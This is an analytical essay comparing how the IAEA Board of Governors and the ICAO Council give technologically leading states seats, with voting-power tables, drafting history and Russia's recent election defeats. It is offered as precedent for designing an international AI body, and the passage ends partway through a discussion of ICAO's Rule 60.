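# Reserved seats for technologically advanced states: the IAEA Board of Governors, the ICAO Council and bodies for AI

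## What the two governing bodies do and how states reach them

States that set up an international body for advanced AI would have to decide whether the countries that lead in the technology should have guaranteed seats on its board. The founders of two older organisations faced that decision with earlier technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), set up under a 1944 treaty and based in Montréal, sets the technical rules for flights between countries. In both, a state's standing in the technology can help it get a seat on the governing body.

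Writers on AI governance have often used the IAEA and ICAO as models. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) has a chapter on each, alongside chapters on bodies for physics, climate science and finance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws the lesson from the IAEA that international agreements often give "extra power" to nations with advanced capabilities while also spreading seats by region. That is a fair summary, but "extra power" can mean several different things, and it matters which of them the two agencies offer.

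### A plenary and a smaller body

Each agency has a plenary, where every member state sits, and a smaller governing body that runs the organisation between sessions.

The IAEA's plenary body, the General Conference, meets every year and had 178 members when Wasil and colleagues wrote. The smaller Board of Governors has grown from 23 members to 35, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), the summary of an archival study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Thirteen of the 35 hold designated seats. The outgoing Board picks them as the members most advanced in nuclear technology, adjusting the selection so that every region has at least one. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, half of them each year. In September 2025, the IAEA announced eleven elected states (IAEA, 2025).

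According to ICAO, its 193 states meet every three years as the Assembly and elect all 36 members of a smaller body, the Council. Council seats are divided into three groups. For 2025–2028, ICAO lists ten states "of chief importance in air transport" (Part I), twelve that contribute most to air navigation facilities (Part II) and fourteen that ensure geographic representation (Part III).

ICAO's Assembly has much more control over the Council than the IAEA's General Conference has over the Board. The Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948), makes the Council "responsible to the Assembly" and obliges it to carry out the Assembly's directions. The Assembly can also change the budget as it likes. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board has general authority to carry out the Agency's functions. Delegates to the General Conference can discuss anything within the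 Statute's scope and make recommendations about it, but if they dislike the Board's budget they can only send it back with comments. On paper, then, a state that fails to get onto the IAEA Board loses more than a state that fails to get onto the ICAO Council.

### What a seat gives its holder

The Board's most consequential work concerns safeguards, the accounts, inspections and other checks the Agency uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Board approves the agreements under which states accept these checks. No article of the Statute explicitly grants this power. It follows from Article III.A.5, which authorises the Agency to apply safeguards at a state's request, read together with Article VI.F, which gives the Board authority to carry out the Agency's functions. Article XI comes closest to an explicit grant, since the Board approves each assistance project and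 the project agreement must include safeguards.

The power to judge non-compliance is explicit. Article XII.C lays down the steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it.
3. The Board reports the matter to all members and to the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations.
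4. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

The Board can make a finding by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so if all 35 vote, 18 states can send a case to the Security Council. Suspending a member's rights requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, which can act only if the Board recommends it.

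Wasil and colleagues write that the Agency has no authority to take action directly and only provides information to the Security Council and member states. This slightly understates the text, given step 4, but stopping assistance hurts only states that receive it. For other states, the consequence that matters is referral to the Security Council, which the Board decides by vote. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors found Iran in violation of its obligations, the Agency reported it to the Security Council, and a series of sanctions followed.

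The ICAO Council mainly sets international standards for all contracting states, on matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. It issues them as annexes to the Chicago Convention. Adopting an annex requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council, currently 24 of 36 members. The annex then goes to all contracting states and takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of them (currently 97 of 193) register disapproval. A state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

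The Council also decides disputes about the Convention that two states cannot settle by negotiation, and either state can bring the case. The losing side can appeal to an agreed arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice, which ICAO now reads in place of the earlier court that the Convention names. Most decisions are suspended during an appeal. States must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision, and the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

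Two smaller ICAO provisions reduce the advantage of holding a Council seat. Any member state may take part, without a vote, when the Council considers a question that especially affects that state's interests, and no Council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The IAEA Statute contains neither provision. It leaves attendance by states outside the Board to the Board's rules of procedure, and it does not bar a Board member from voting on its own compliance.

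A seat also gives a state influence beyond its formal vote. ICAO describes its Council as seeking consensus "in every instance". When members negotiate a text until nobody objects, much of a state's influence comes from being present during the drafting.

### Seat, category, weighted vote, veto

Founders who want to give strong states more say have at least four devices available.

A state gets a reserved seat by meeting a stated test, without a vote of the general membership. A category of elected seats is open only to states of a certain kind, and the membership votes on which of them fill it. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, as members with larger financial quotas do in the International Monetary Fund. A veto lets one member block a decision however many others favour it, as any of the five permanent members can in the UN Security Council.

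Suppose an organisation has 40 member states and a council of ten, which decides by simple majority. State A has the best technology but few allies. The table shows how A fares under each device. In the weighted case, A has four votes and the other nine council members have one each, so a majority is seven of the 13 votes.

| Device | Is A on the council? | A's votes | Allies A needs to pass a proposal | Can the others pass one against A? | How often A's vote decides |
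|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | Yes, while it meets the test | 1 of 10 | 5 | Yes, with 6 members | 25% |
| Category of elected seats | Only if enough of the 40 vote for it | 1 of 10, or none | 5, if elected | Yes, with 6 members | 25%, or 0% |
| Weighted vote | Assumed | 4 of 13 | 3 | Yes, with 7 members | 82% |
| Veto | Assumed | 1 of 10 | 5 | No | 50% |

The last column assumes that each of the other nine members is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the rest. That gives 2⁹ = 512 possible splits, and the percentage is the share of them in which A's vote changes the result (the Penrose–Banzhaf measure). With one ordinary vote, A decides only when exactly five of the others are in favour, which happens in 126 splits. With four votes, A decides when between three and six of the others are in favour, which happens in 420 splits. With a veto, A decides when at least five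 of the others are in favour, which happens in 256 splits. Real governments do not vote this way, so the ranking of the rows is more useful than the exact figures.

Once A is on the council, a reserved seat is worth exactly as much as an elected one. The two differ only in whether A gets there. Four votes score higher than a veto because they help A pass its own proposals as well as block others, while a veto can only block. But seven of the other nine members can still bind A against its will when it has four votes, so a government that mainly fears an unwelcome decision would prefer the veto.

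A body that decides by consensus also gives every member a veto, even if its rules don't mention one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

### One member, one vote

Each member of the IAEA Board and the ICAO Council has one vote, and none has a veto. The closest the IAEA Statute came to a veto was a one-time condition that at least three of five named states (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) ratify it before it could enter into force. Russia, which has a designated seat on the Board, has the same voting power as Niger, which won an elected seat in 2025. If all 35 members took part and the others voted by coin toss, each of these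 two states would cast the deciding vote about 14% of the time.

Both formulas give some states a more continuous presence on the governing body. The IAEA's thirteen designated members serve for one year, but the outgoing Board can designate the same states again and again. Elected members, with minor exceptions, must stand down after two years. If 178 states belong to the Agency and 13 of them sit by designation, the other 165 share 22 seats, and with perfectly even rotation each would serve two years in every fifteen. The real rotation is less even because most of the elected seats are allocated by region. A designated state can therefore follow a safeguards case from the first inspection report to the last resolution, while an elected state may well join partway through and leave before the end.

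Reserved seats can let the states that hold them block a decision if they vote together. Setting the amount of the IAEA budget takes two-thirds of those voting, or 24 votes if all 35 Board members vote, so twelve members can block it, and the designated group has thirteen. ICAO's ten Part I states could not block a technical standard on their own, because that takes thirteen Council members. The IAEA's designated states are unlikely to vote as a bloc, since they include both Russia and the United States, but anyone designing a new body should still check whether the states with reserved seats could block a two-thirds vote, as well as whether they would hold a simple majority.

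The equal vote expresses sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size, wealth or technology. Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute contains this principle, while Article VI requires the outgoing Board to pick the "most advanced" members. The two provisions are compatible if sovereign equality means equal votes and obligations but not an equal chance of a seat. Members with little prospect of a seat have reason to find that interpretation inadequate. VCDNP counts twelve that cannot join the Board at all because they belong to no regional group. In a speech published by the Embassy of Ghana, an outgoing chair of the Board told governors that work on the sovereign equality of members was continuing, "though not easy".

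Russia's position in the two agencies shows how much depends on who chooses the members. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), delivered when the Board made its designations in June, called it "unacceptable" that Russia, as a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty of another IAEA member. It also acknowledged that the designations rested on Article VI.A.1, under which states are judged on their nuclear technology. Russia kept its place despite the objection. At ICAO, where all 193 states vote on every seat, Russia is in none of the three parts of the Council for 2025–2028.

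## How the IAEA Board designates its most advanced members

Under Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board first designates the ten states that are "most advanced" in nuclear technology. The article treats producing source materials as part of that technology. Source materials are essentially thorium and unenriched uranium, so a large mining industry counts in a state's favour alongside reactors and laboratories. The Board then considers eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member.

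The size of the Board can therefore vary. If *u* areas have none of the ten, there are 10 + *u* designated seats, and the 22 elected seats bring the total to 32 + *u*. The table gives the total for today's Board and for the two extremes.

| Where the ten most advanced members are | *u* | Designated seats | Whole Board | Designated share | Votes that block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
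| At least one in every area | 0 | 10 | 32 | 31% | 11 |
| In five of the eight areas (today) | 3 | 13 | 35 | 37% | 12 |
| All in one area | 7 | 17 | 39 | 44% | 14 |

The number of designated seats rises when the ten leading states are concentrated in fewer areas, because each area without one of the ten also gets a seat. The designated members never reach a majority, but today they can block a two-thirds decision with one vote to spare. If the ten were spread over all eight areas, the designated members would be one vote short of blocking such a decision.

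The formula can produce odd results when states move into or out of the top ten. Suppose Brazil has its seat as the most advanced member in Latin America, the Netherlands has one of the ten, and Brazil then overtakes the Netherlands. Brazil moves into the ten, Latin America no longer needs a separate seat, and the Board shrinks to 34. The Netherlands loses its place, while Brazil only keeps the seat it already had. Or suppose another Far Eastern state built a programme the size of Japan's and pushed Russia out of the ten. Eastern Europe would then have none of the ten, and the Board would have to add the most advanced state there, which would almost certainly be Russia. The most advanced state in an area therefore keeps a seat even if it drops out of the ten. Germany lacks this protection because it shares an area with France and the United Kingdom.

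The Board must designate these members at least sixty days before the General Conference's annual session, and it usually does so in June. The new one-year terms start when that session ends. "Outgoing" means the current Board, including the thirteen states whose designations are about to run out. Article VI sets no special majority for this decision, so a simple majority of those voting is enough. If all 35 members vote, the thirteen need five more votes to designate themselves again. The General Conference does not vote on the designations. The Board informs it of the names in a short notice, such as the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025).

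### The draft that rewarded contributions

Bechhoefer and Stein, two lawyers who had worked on the American side of the negotiations, published *Atoms for Peace* (1957) before the Agency existed. They write that the composition of the Board was the hardest question to settle, and that the negotiators rejected two simpler methods. Weighted voting based on contributions failed largely because nobody could find a good way to compare contributions of different materials. The negotiators also gave up on permanent seats for the leading atomic powers because they could not write criteria that would hold over the long term.

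In July 1955 the Soviet Union insisted that no state should have a privileged position in the Agency, but in October it proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including itself, should also have permanent seats on the Board.

Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the draft that went to governments in August 1955. The draft gave the Board sixteen seats. Five were for the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium). Five were for the principal producers and contributors of source material, and the General Conference would elect the last six. Under this draft, a state had to contribute something to the Agency to hold one of the first ten seats.

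About forty governments sent comments, many of them critical. According to VCDNP, Israel wrote that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Several governments objected in particular to the seats for uranium producers. Burma feared a monopoly by a few countries, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to be the test, the countries that claimed it should have to prove it, but the Statute never included a procedure for doing so.

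Belgium, whose uranium came from its colony in the Congo, argued that uranium producers should have seats as a right because there would be no Agency without them. India's delegate, by contrast, warned in March 1956 that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would have "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

Both delegates were speaking in a working group of twelve states, which met in Washington from February to April 1956. It consisted of the eight authors of the draft plus Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union. The group settled on 23 seats:

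- five for the members most advanced in atomic technology, wherever they were;
- five, on the assumptions of the time, for the most advanced member of each area that had none of those five;
- two for uranium producers, drawn from a closed list of Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal;
- one for a supplier of technical assistance;
- ten for the General Conference to elect.

The Board's size could vary from the start. Bechhoefer and Stein point out that it would have 23 members only if the five most advanced states came from three areas, and would otherwise be larger or smaller.

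India's proposal for eight regions became the list of areas in the Statute, with two names changed. One of these areas was South Asia, where India was the obvious candidate for the designated seat. India had less success with its main complaint, as the elected share of the Board rose only from 38% in the first draft to 43%.

The bigger change was that a state no longer had to give the Agency anything to hold a designated seat, as long as it was advanced enough. Denmark and Iran tried to reverse this at the conference that adopted the Statute in the autumn of 1956, proposing that the Board take contributions into account when it made designations. The Danish delegate said that nobody in the room would want a state to sit because of its technology if it was unwilling to help others. South Africa's delegate replied that it would be hard to value contributions, or even to decide which transactions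 counted. Weighted voting had failed because of much the same difficulty. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment.

South Africa's objection was fair, but the test that survived is no easier to apply. Tons of uranium and years of technical training can at least be counted, but deciding which members are "most advanced" requires somebody to weigh reactors against mines and research laboratories, and the Statute does not specify how much weight each should have.

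Other amendments came closer to passing. Liberia's proposal to split Africa and the Middle East into separate areas lost by 31 votes to 15, with 20 abstentions. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria wanted an understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get two of the elected seats, but their amendment failed on a vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. The conference then adopted the whole article by 71 votes to 1. The twelve negotiating states had all defended their text, and the American delegate argued that changing even one small part would affect the whole. The twelve did make two concessions. The General Conference would put a review of the Statute on the agenda of its fifth annual session, and all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission, which was to set up the Agency, went to states from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

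### The first designations

In 1957 there was no outgoing Board, so the Preparatory Commission made the first designations. It named Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five most advanced members. For the areas with none of these five, it chose Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. Czechoslovakia and Portugal took the two seats for uranium producers, and Sweden took the seat for a supplier of technical assistance.

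Eleven of these thirteen states had belonged to the twelve-member working group that wrote the formula. The twelfth member, Belgium, was on the closed list of uranium producers, which had to take turns because none could hold the seat two years running. The same twelve states made up two-thirds of the Preparatory Commission that chose the names, so the states that wrote the formula were also the first to apply it. This doesn't show that the choices were wrong, because the working group had brought together the states with the most uranium and the most expertise, and any honest ranking would have included most of them.

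Choosing even the top five states involved some judgement. Bechhoefer and Stein count the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Soviet Union as the four states that then produced substantial amounts of fissionable material and were unlikely to need the Agency's help. They group France with the states that had uranium to offer, such as Belgium and Australia, but France still got the fifth place.

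### Who has kept a seat

The two lawyers predicted that the top five could claim "what amounts in fact to a permanent membership" as long as they kept their lead. The lists show that they were right, and the description also fits several other states. The table covers only designations under Article VI.A.1, so it omits the three seats for uranium producers and technical assistance, which an amendment abolished in 1973.

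| State | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, Soviet Union/Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany (West Germany in 1973) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | No | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | Yes |
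| **Number of designated seats** | **10** | **10** | **12** | **13** |

Nine states are on all four lists, counting Russia as the successor of the Soviet Union. Most newcomers joined when the Board grew, without displacing another state. West Germany and Italy joined when the number of "most advanced" seats rose from five to nine, and China when it rose from nine to ten. Because the lists cover only four dates, they can miss changes in between, including South Africa's long absence.

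Some delegates in the 1956 working group already called the seats permanent. VCDNP reports that in 1969, when members were discussing an enlargement, the United States spoke of "11 de facto permanent members", although Article VI.A.1 then provided only ten seats. The most likely explanation is that the United States was counting both Argentina and Brazil. In 1957 Brazil had a designated seat and Argentina an elected one, and in 1963 it was the other way round. Together with the nine states that never left, they bring the total to eleven.

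Pakistan went further in the same debate, arguing that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only states with nuclear weapons could claim them. Few delegations agreed. The proposal would have ended the designations of Australia, Canada, India and Japan, none of which had tested a nuclear weapon at the time.

The 1956 text also suggests that the drafters expected the leading states to stay on the Board. They barred the uranium producers and the supplier of technical assistance from holding the same seat two years in a row, and elected members from immediate re-election, but they put no such limit on the most advanced members.

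### Two seats that take turns

Argentina and Brazil still alternate between designated and elected seats. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2022) lists Argentina as a designated member, and the IAEA's announcement (2022) lists Brazil among the states elected that year. Two years later, Brazil was designated, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024), and Argentina was elected, according to the IAEA (2024).

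The swap began before 2022. Brazil finished an elected term in 2020 and stayed on by designation, according to a memorandum by the IAEA (2020). Brazil was again one of the eleven states elected in September 2026, according to Yicai's Chinese news item *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). It therefore cannot hold Latin America's designated seat in 2026–27, and the pattern suggests that Argentina does.

Argentina and Brazil can alternate between elected and designated seats because the ban on immediate re-election applies only from one elected term to the next. Two states that keep swapping seats in this way can both stay on the Board indefinitely. This is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which reserves designated seats for the most advanced members. The two countries have comparable nuclear programmes, and a fair-minded judge might rank either one higher, but their ranking cannot have reversed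 every two years.

Western Europe has a changing seat too, and here the turns are shorter. France, Germany and the United Kingdom are on every recent list. The fourth West European name is different each year:

| Term | West European state in the changing seat | Its neighbouring elected term |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Switzerland | 2020–22 |
| 2023–24 | Finland | 2021–23 |
| 2024–25 | Belgium | 2025–27 |
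| 2025–26 | Netherlands | 2023–25 |

The Board's notices name Switzerland, Belgium and the Netherlands as designated members. Finland must also have been designated, because its elected term ended in 2023 (IAEA, 2021) and it was on the next Board without a new election (IAEA, 2023). Belgium had an earlier designation too, since it was on the Board described by the IAEA (2019) without having won election in either of the two preceding rounds. Each of the four states in the table serves three years in a row, two by election and one by designation, and then leaves the Board.

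If the pattern held in June 2026, the seat went to a West European state whose elected term was ending that September. Only Italy and Luxembourg fit that description, and Luxembourg has no nuclear industry. If Italy was chosen, it rejoined the designated group it had belonged to in 1973.

The second step of Article VI.A.1 gives an area one seat at most, and only if none of the world's ten most advanced states is there. All four designated West European states must therefore be among those ten. By filling the changing seat, the Board formally found that Switzerland was in the top ten in 2022, Finland in 2023, Belgium in 2024 and the Netherlands in 2025. These findings are awkward because South Korea, which designs and exports power reactors, had to be elected to the Board in 2023.

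South Korea's omission had bothered some members for decades. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), a report on consultations among member states, includes the idea of increasing the number of globally advanced members from ten to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would take the extra places. Five delegations supported a version of this idea, and sixteen opposed any change in the size of the Board. Nobody seems to have suggested that the two states replace the lowest-ranked of the ten instead.

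It would have been difficult to identify that state, because the Board publishes its designated members in alphabetical order, without ranking them or saying which ten qualify worldwide and which three represent their areas. VCDNP found that only the notice for the first General Conference, in 1957, had made the distinction. Readers have to infer it from recent lists, and the natural inference is that Australia, Brazil and South Africa hold the three area seats.

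Delegations at the 1995 consultations could not agree on any of the possible criteria in papers from the Philippines and Belgium. They concluded that the existing practice of "designating members to the Board in alphabetical order" was satisfactory for the time being. The alphabet determines only the order in which the names are listed, after the governors have agreed on them. Because the list is unranked, the governors do not have to tell any government that it came eleventh, and a government that suspects it did has nothing specific to contest.

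### The charge of self-perpetuation

Since 2015, Iran has used a recurring General Conference agenda item to attack this arrangement. It objects to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states, which in its view subordinates the representative General Conference to a body that most members could never sit on. The United Kingdom and the United States responded without denying that the same states keep their seats. In VCDNP's account, the United Kingdom said that the Board remained the Agency's highest policy-making body, and the United States said that the right way to change the Board's composition was an amendment adopted in 1999 but still not in force.

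During a 1977 debate on enlargement, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, complained that the ban on immediate re-election treated elected members worse than designated ones. In 1988 the Philippines said that an agency open to all states could not justify different classes of Board member. Iran was also a late critic of the designation system.

Judging by the lists, "quasi-permanent" is accurate for most of the thirteen. Iran overstates its case when it says that most members could never sit on the Board, since any member admitted to an area group can stand for election, though it may wait a long time. Whether "self-perpetuating" is accurate depends on who has the votes. The designated members, including those for uranium and technical assistance, had 13 of 23 votes on the Board of 1957 and 13 of 25 in 1963, so they could have renewed the designations without any elected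 member's support. The enlargement of 1973 left them with 12 of 34 votes, and the elected members have had a majority ever since.

So the designated states now need the agreement of some elected members every June to keep their seats, and they get it. Those elected members may accept the ranking, or they may not think it worth a dispute with the most powerful states in the Agency. Some also benefit from the present system. For example, a West European state in line for the changing seat has little reason to demand a strict technical ranking under which it might not qualify.

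### South Africa and Egypt

The Board's elected majority has affected a designation at least once. South Africa held the designated seat for its area from 1957, but in June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt. South Africa's opponents objected to apartheid. The decision is very hard to defend if "most advanced" is a technical test. South Africa was developing its own enrichment process and was a major producer of uranium, which expressly counts in a state's favour under the Statute. Egypt had one small research reactor, supplied by the Soviet Union.

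The Board could deny South Africa its designated seat by simple majority, without amending the Statute. Suspending South Africa's rights as a member would have required a two-thirds majority in the General Conference. In 1963 the designated members had enough votes on the Board to save South Africa's seat if they voted together, but in 1977 they no longer did.

Until then, South Africa had kept the designated seat for its area even though the other states there shunned it. In 1996 Morocco's ambassador recalled that the African group had excluded South Africa throughout apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards. A state outside the group had little chance of an elected seat, because the groups decide among themselves whose turn it is. Under Article VI.A.1, however, a state's area depends only on its location, so South Africa could be designated without the group's support. South Africa regained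 the seat after apartheid and is on the 2025–26 list.

The Board redesignated Russia in June 2026 despite the European Union's protest. Russia's technical claim is much stronger than Egypt's was in 1977, and no other state in Eastern Europe could plausibly replace it. But in 1977, under the same sentence of the Statute, a majority of governors chose Egypt over a more advanced state.

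## How the ICAO Assembly elects states of chief importance

At ICAO, unlike at the IAEA, the whole membership votes on which countries fill the seats for states of chief importance. In 2022, more than half of the voting states did not vote for Russia, and it lost a seat it had held since the 1970s. More than half again did not vote for it in 2025.

### Article 50(b) and the first Councils

Article 50(b) of the Chicago Convention requires the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to three groups when it elects the Council: states of chief importance in air transport (Part I), the largest contributors to air navigation facilities (Part II) and states chosen to ensure geographic representation (Part III). The second and third groups are limited to states "not otherwise included".

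The Assembly owes the duty of adequate representation to groups of states, so no single state can claim a seat under it. The article does not list the states in each group, fix the number of seats for each group or set a test of chief importance. The Assembly would clearly breach the article if it elected none of the large aviation countries, but if it elected ten out of eleven, it could fairly argue that the group was adequately represented.

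The formula dates from the Chicago conference of November and December 1944. According to ICAO, the delegates began with four proposals, from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The subcommittee on the new organisation worked from the Canadian draft. On 21 November the British, Canadian and American delegations presented a joint partial draft. The Spectator's *Air Discussions at Chicago* (1944) summarised the draft that week as proposing an assembly and a board made up of a president and a group of directors.

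By the end of the conference, the board had become a Council of 21 elected states. The three groups also appear in the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (text at Lawphil), which set up a provisional organisation to work until the Convention took effect. The provisional Assembly would elect up to 21 states for two years.

The delegates chose the first Interim Council before they left Chicago and, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Executive Council* (1944), kept one place in reserve. The Soviet Union had stayed away from the conference, and members of the provisional organisation later disagreed about how long to wait for it. The United States, Canada and the South American republics wanted to fill the empty seat. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and the European countries mostly wanted to keep it open in case the Soviet Union joined. The formula did not entitle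 the Soviet Union to a seat, so keeping one open would have been a courtesy.

At the first election under the Convention, in 1947, the Assembly set aside eight places for Part I, seven for Part II and six for Part III. ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026) lists the candidates for every election since then. Eleven states stood in Part I, and Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States won. Argentina, Australia and China failed to persuade the Assembly that they were among the eight most important aviation states, but all three then won seats in Part II. Losing in Part I made little practical difference, because a Part II member has the same vote as a Part I member.

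### How the three ballots work

The Assembly's rules of procedure, which ICAO publishes with the election results, turn Article 50(b) into a sequence of votes:

1. Soon after the session opens, the Assembly fixes the maximum number of states that it will elect in each part (Rule 55). The outgoing Council recommends the numbers.
2. States that want to stand in Part I or Part II have 48 hours from the opening to put themselves forward (Rule 56). An earlier announcement under Rule 54 is for information only.
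3. The Part I vote takes place within four days of the opening. The ballot is secret, and each state may vote for as many candidates as there are places, or for fewer (Rules 55 and 59).
4. Part II follows immediately. A candidate that failed in Part I automatically goes forward to Part II unless it opts out (Rule 56).
5. After an interval of about 48 hours, any state that still has no seat may enter Part III, whether or not it stood before (Rules 57 and 58).

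To win a seat in any part of the election, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting (Rule 60). If more candidates reach a majority than there are seats, those with the most votes win. If too few reach a majority, the Assembly holds another ballot among the candidates that failed. Under Rule 61, a tie for the last seat goes to a further ballot. If the candidates tie again, one of them is eliminated by lot.

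Suppose 100 states are filling two places. Each state can vote for two candidates, and a candidate needs at least 51 votes to be elected. If A, B and C receive 70, 60 and 55 votes, all three have a majority, so the two with the most votes, A and B, win. If they receive 70, 45 and 40 votes, only A wins, and the Assembly votes again on B and C.

Every state that submits a ballot counts towards the total that determines how many votes a candidate needs, even if the state votes for only one or two candidates. Leaving a candidate off a ballot therefore hurts that candidate as much as voting against it would. Not voting at all hurts the candidate less, because it lowers the number of votes needed.

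When there are exactly as many candidates as places, each voter can vote for all of them. The candidates therefore do not compete with one another, and a candidate can lose only if at least half of the voters leave it out.

### Who has held the Part I places

Brazil, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States won seats in every election in the table. The table shows the main changes in the rest of the group. The Assembly did not divide the election into three parts in 1950 and 1953, because there were no more candidates than seats on the whole Council.

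| Election | Part I places | Candidates | Winners besides Brazil, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 8 | 11 | Belgium, Mexico, Netherlands |
| 1956 | 8 | 15 | Australia, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 1962 | 9 | 9 | Australia, Italy, Netherlands, Norway |
| 1965 | 9 | 9 | Australia, Italy, Sweden, West Germany |
| 1968 | 9 | 9 | Australia, Italy, Japan, West Germany |
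| 1971 | 9 | 10 | Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, West Germany |
| 1974 | 10 | 11 | Australia, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, West Germany |
| 1977–2001 | 10 | 10 | Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union/Russia |
| 2004–2019 | 11 | 11 | Australia, China, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| 2022 and 2025 | 11 | 11 | Australia, China, Germany, Italy, Japan |

Early elections to Part I were contested. In 1956 fifteen states, including India, the Philippines and Venezuela, stood for eight places. Sweden stood that year, Denmark in 1959, Norway in 1962 and Sweden again in 1965, which looks like a Nordic rotation similar to the changing West European seat on the IAEA Board. ICAO acknowledges that some Council members represent a group of neighbouring states under rotation agreements.

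The Soviet Union first stood in 1971, as the tenth candidate for nine Part I places, and Australia lost. Australia then won a seat in Part II, as it had in 1947. When the Council grew in 1973, the Netherlands took an additional Part I place without opposition, but lost it a year later, when Australia returned to Part I.

No state has lost a Part I place to a rival since 1974. In each of the fifteen regular elections from 1977 to 2019, Part I had exactly as many candidates as places, and every candidate won. Iran's complaint that the same advanced states have "quasi-permanent" membership of the IAEA Board would have applied equally to Part I in those years, even though the whole ICAO membership voted and other states could have stood.

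China's entry into Part I in 2004 did not push out another state either. China had been a candidate in Part II at all ten regular elections from 1974 to 2001. Part I then had ten places, Part II eleven and Part III twelve. An enlargement in 2003 added two places to Part II and one to Part III, making the division 10, 13 and 13. The following year the Assembly changed it to 11, 12 and 13, and China stood in Part I. In effect, one place moved from Part II to Part I along with China. China had joined the most advanced members at the IAEA in a similar way, when their number rose.

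### The votes on Russia

The majority requirement had been a formality in the uncontested elections for Part I until 2022, when it decided the result.

A majority of *n* voting states is *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is even and (*n* + 1)/2 when *n* is odd, so the number of votes required for election shows how many states voted, to within one. In 2022 the requirement was 86 votes, according to FlightGlobal, so 170 or 171 states voted. Aviation Week's *Russia Loses Seat On ICAO Council; Vows To Maintain Safety Standards* gives the figure as 170. In 2025 the requirement was 93, so 184 or 185 states voted. According to ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026), 185 states were eligible that day, after six had lost their votes for unpaid contributions, and 184 voted.

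| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Places and candidates in Part I | 11 and 11 | 11 and 11 |
| States voting | 170 | 184 |
| Votes needed | 86 | 93 |
| Votes for Russia | 80 (47.1%) | 87 (47.3%) |
| Votes for the ten winners | 147 to 152 | 154 to 167 |
| Russia in Part II | Did not stand | 62 votes, 93 needed |
| Russia in Part III | Did not stand | 63 votes, 92 needed |

Russia fell six votes short both times, with almost the same share of the vote. In 2025 each of the 184 voters could have supported all eleven candidates. Between 17 and 30 voters left out each winner, while 97 left out Russia.

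The ballot is secret, but public statements give some idea of why states voted as they did. Before the 2022 vote, Canada and European governments announced that they would oppose Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February. Russia's representative called the result "a purely political step" that had nothing to do with the country's position in civil aviation, NDTV reported. In 2025 Russia's opponents also had a complaint about aviation itself, because the ICAO Council had condemned Russia for interfering with satellite navigation signals, which Russia denies doing. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told Reuters that Russia was making the airspace "more dangerous, not more safe".

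None of these objections was that Russian air transport had become too small to qualify. A government could accept that Russia was of chief importance and still vote against it, and no rule required governments to explain their votes.

### The empty place and Rule 60

After each defeat, Russia asked for another ballot, and Rule 60 appears to provide for one. If fewer states win a majority than there are places, "there shall be another ballot" among the states that failed to win one. Ten states had won majorities for the eleven places, and Russia was the only candidate left.

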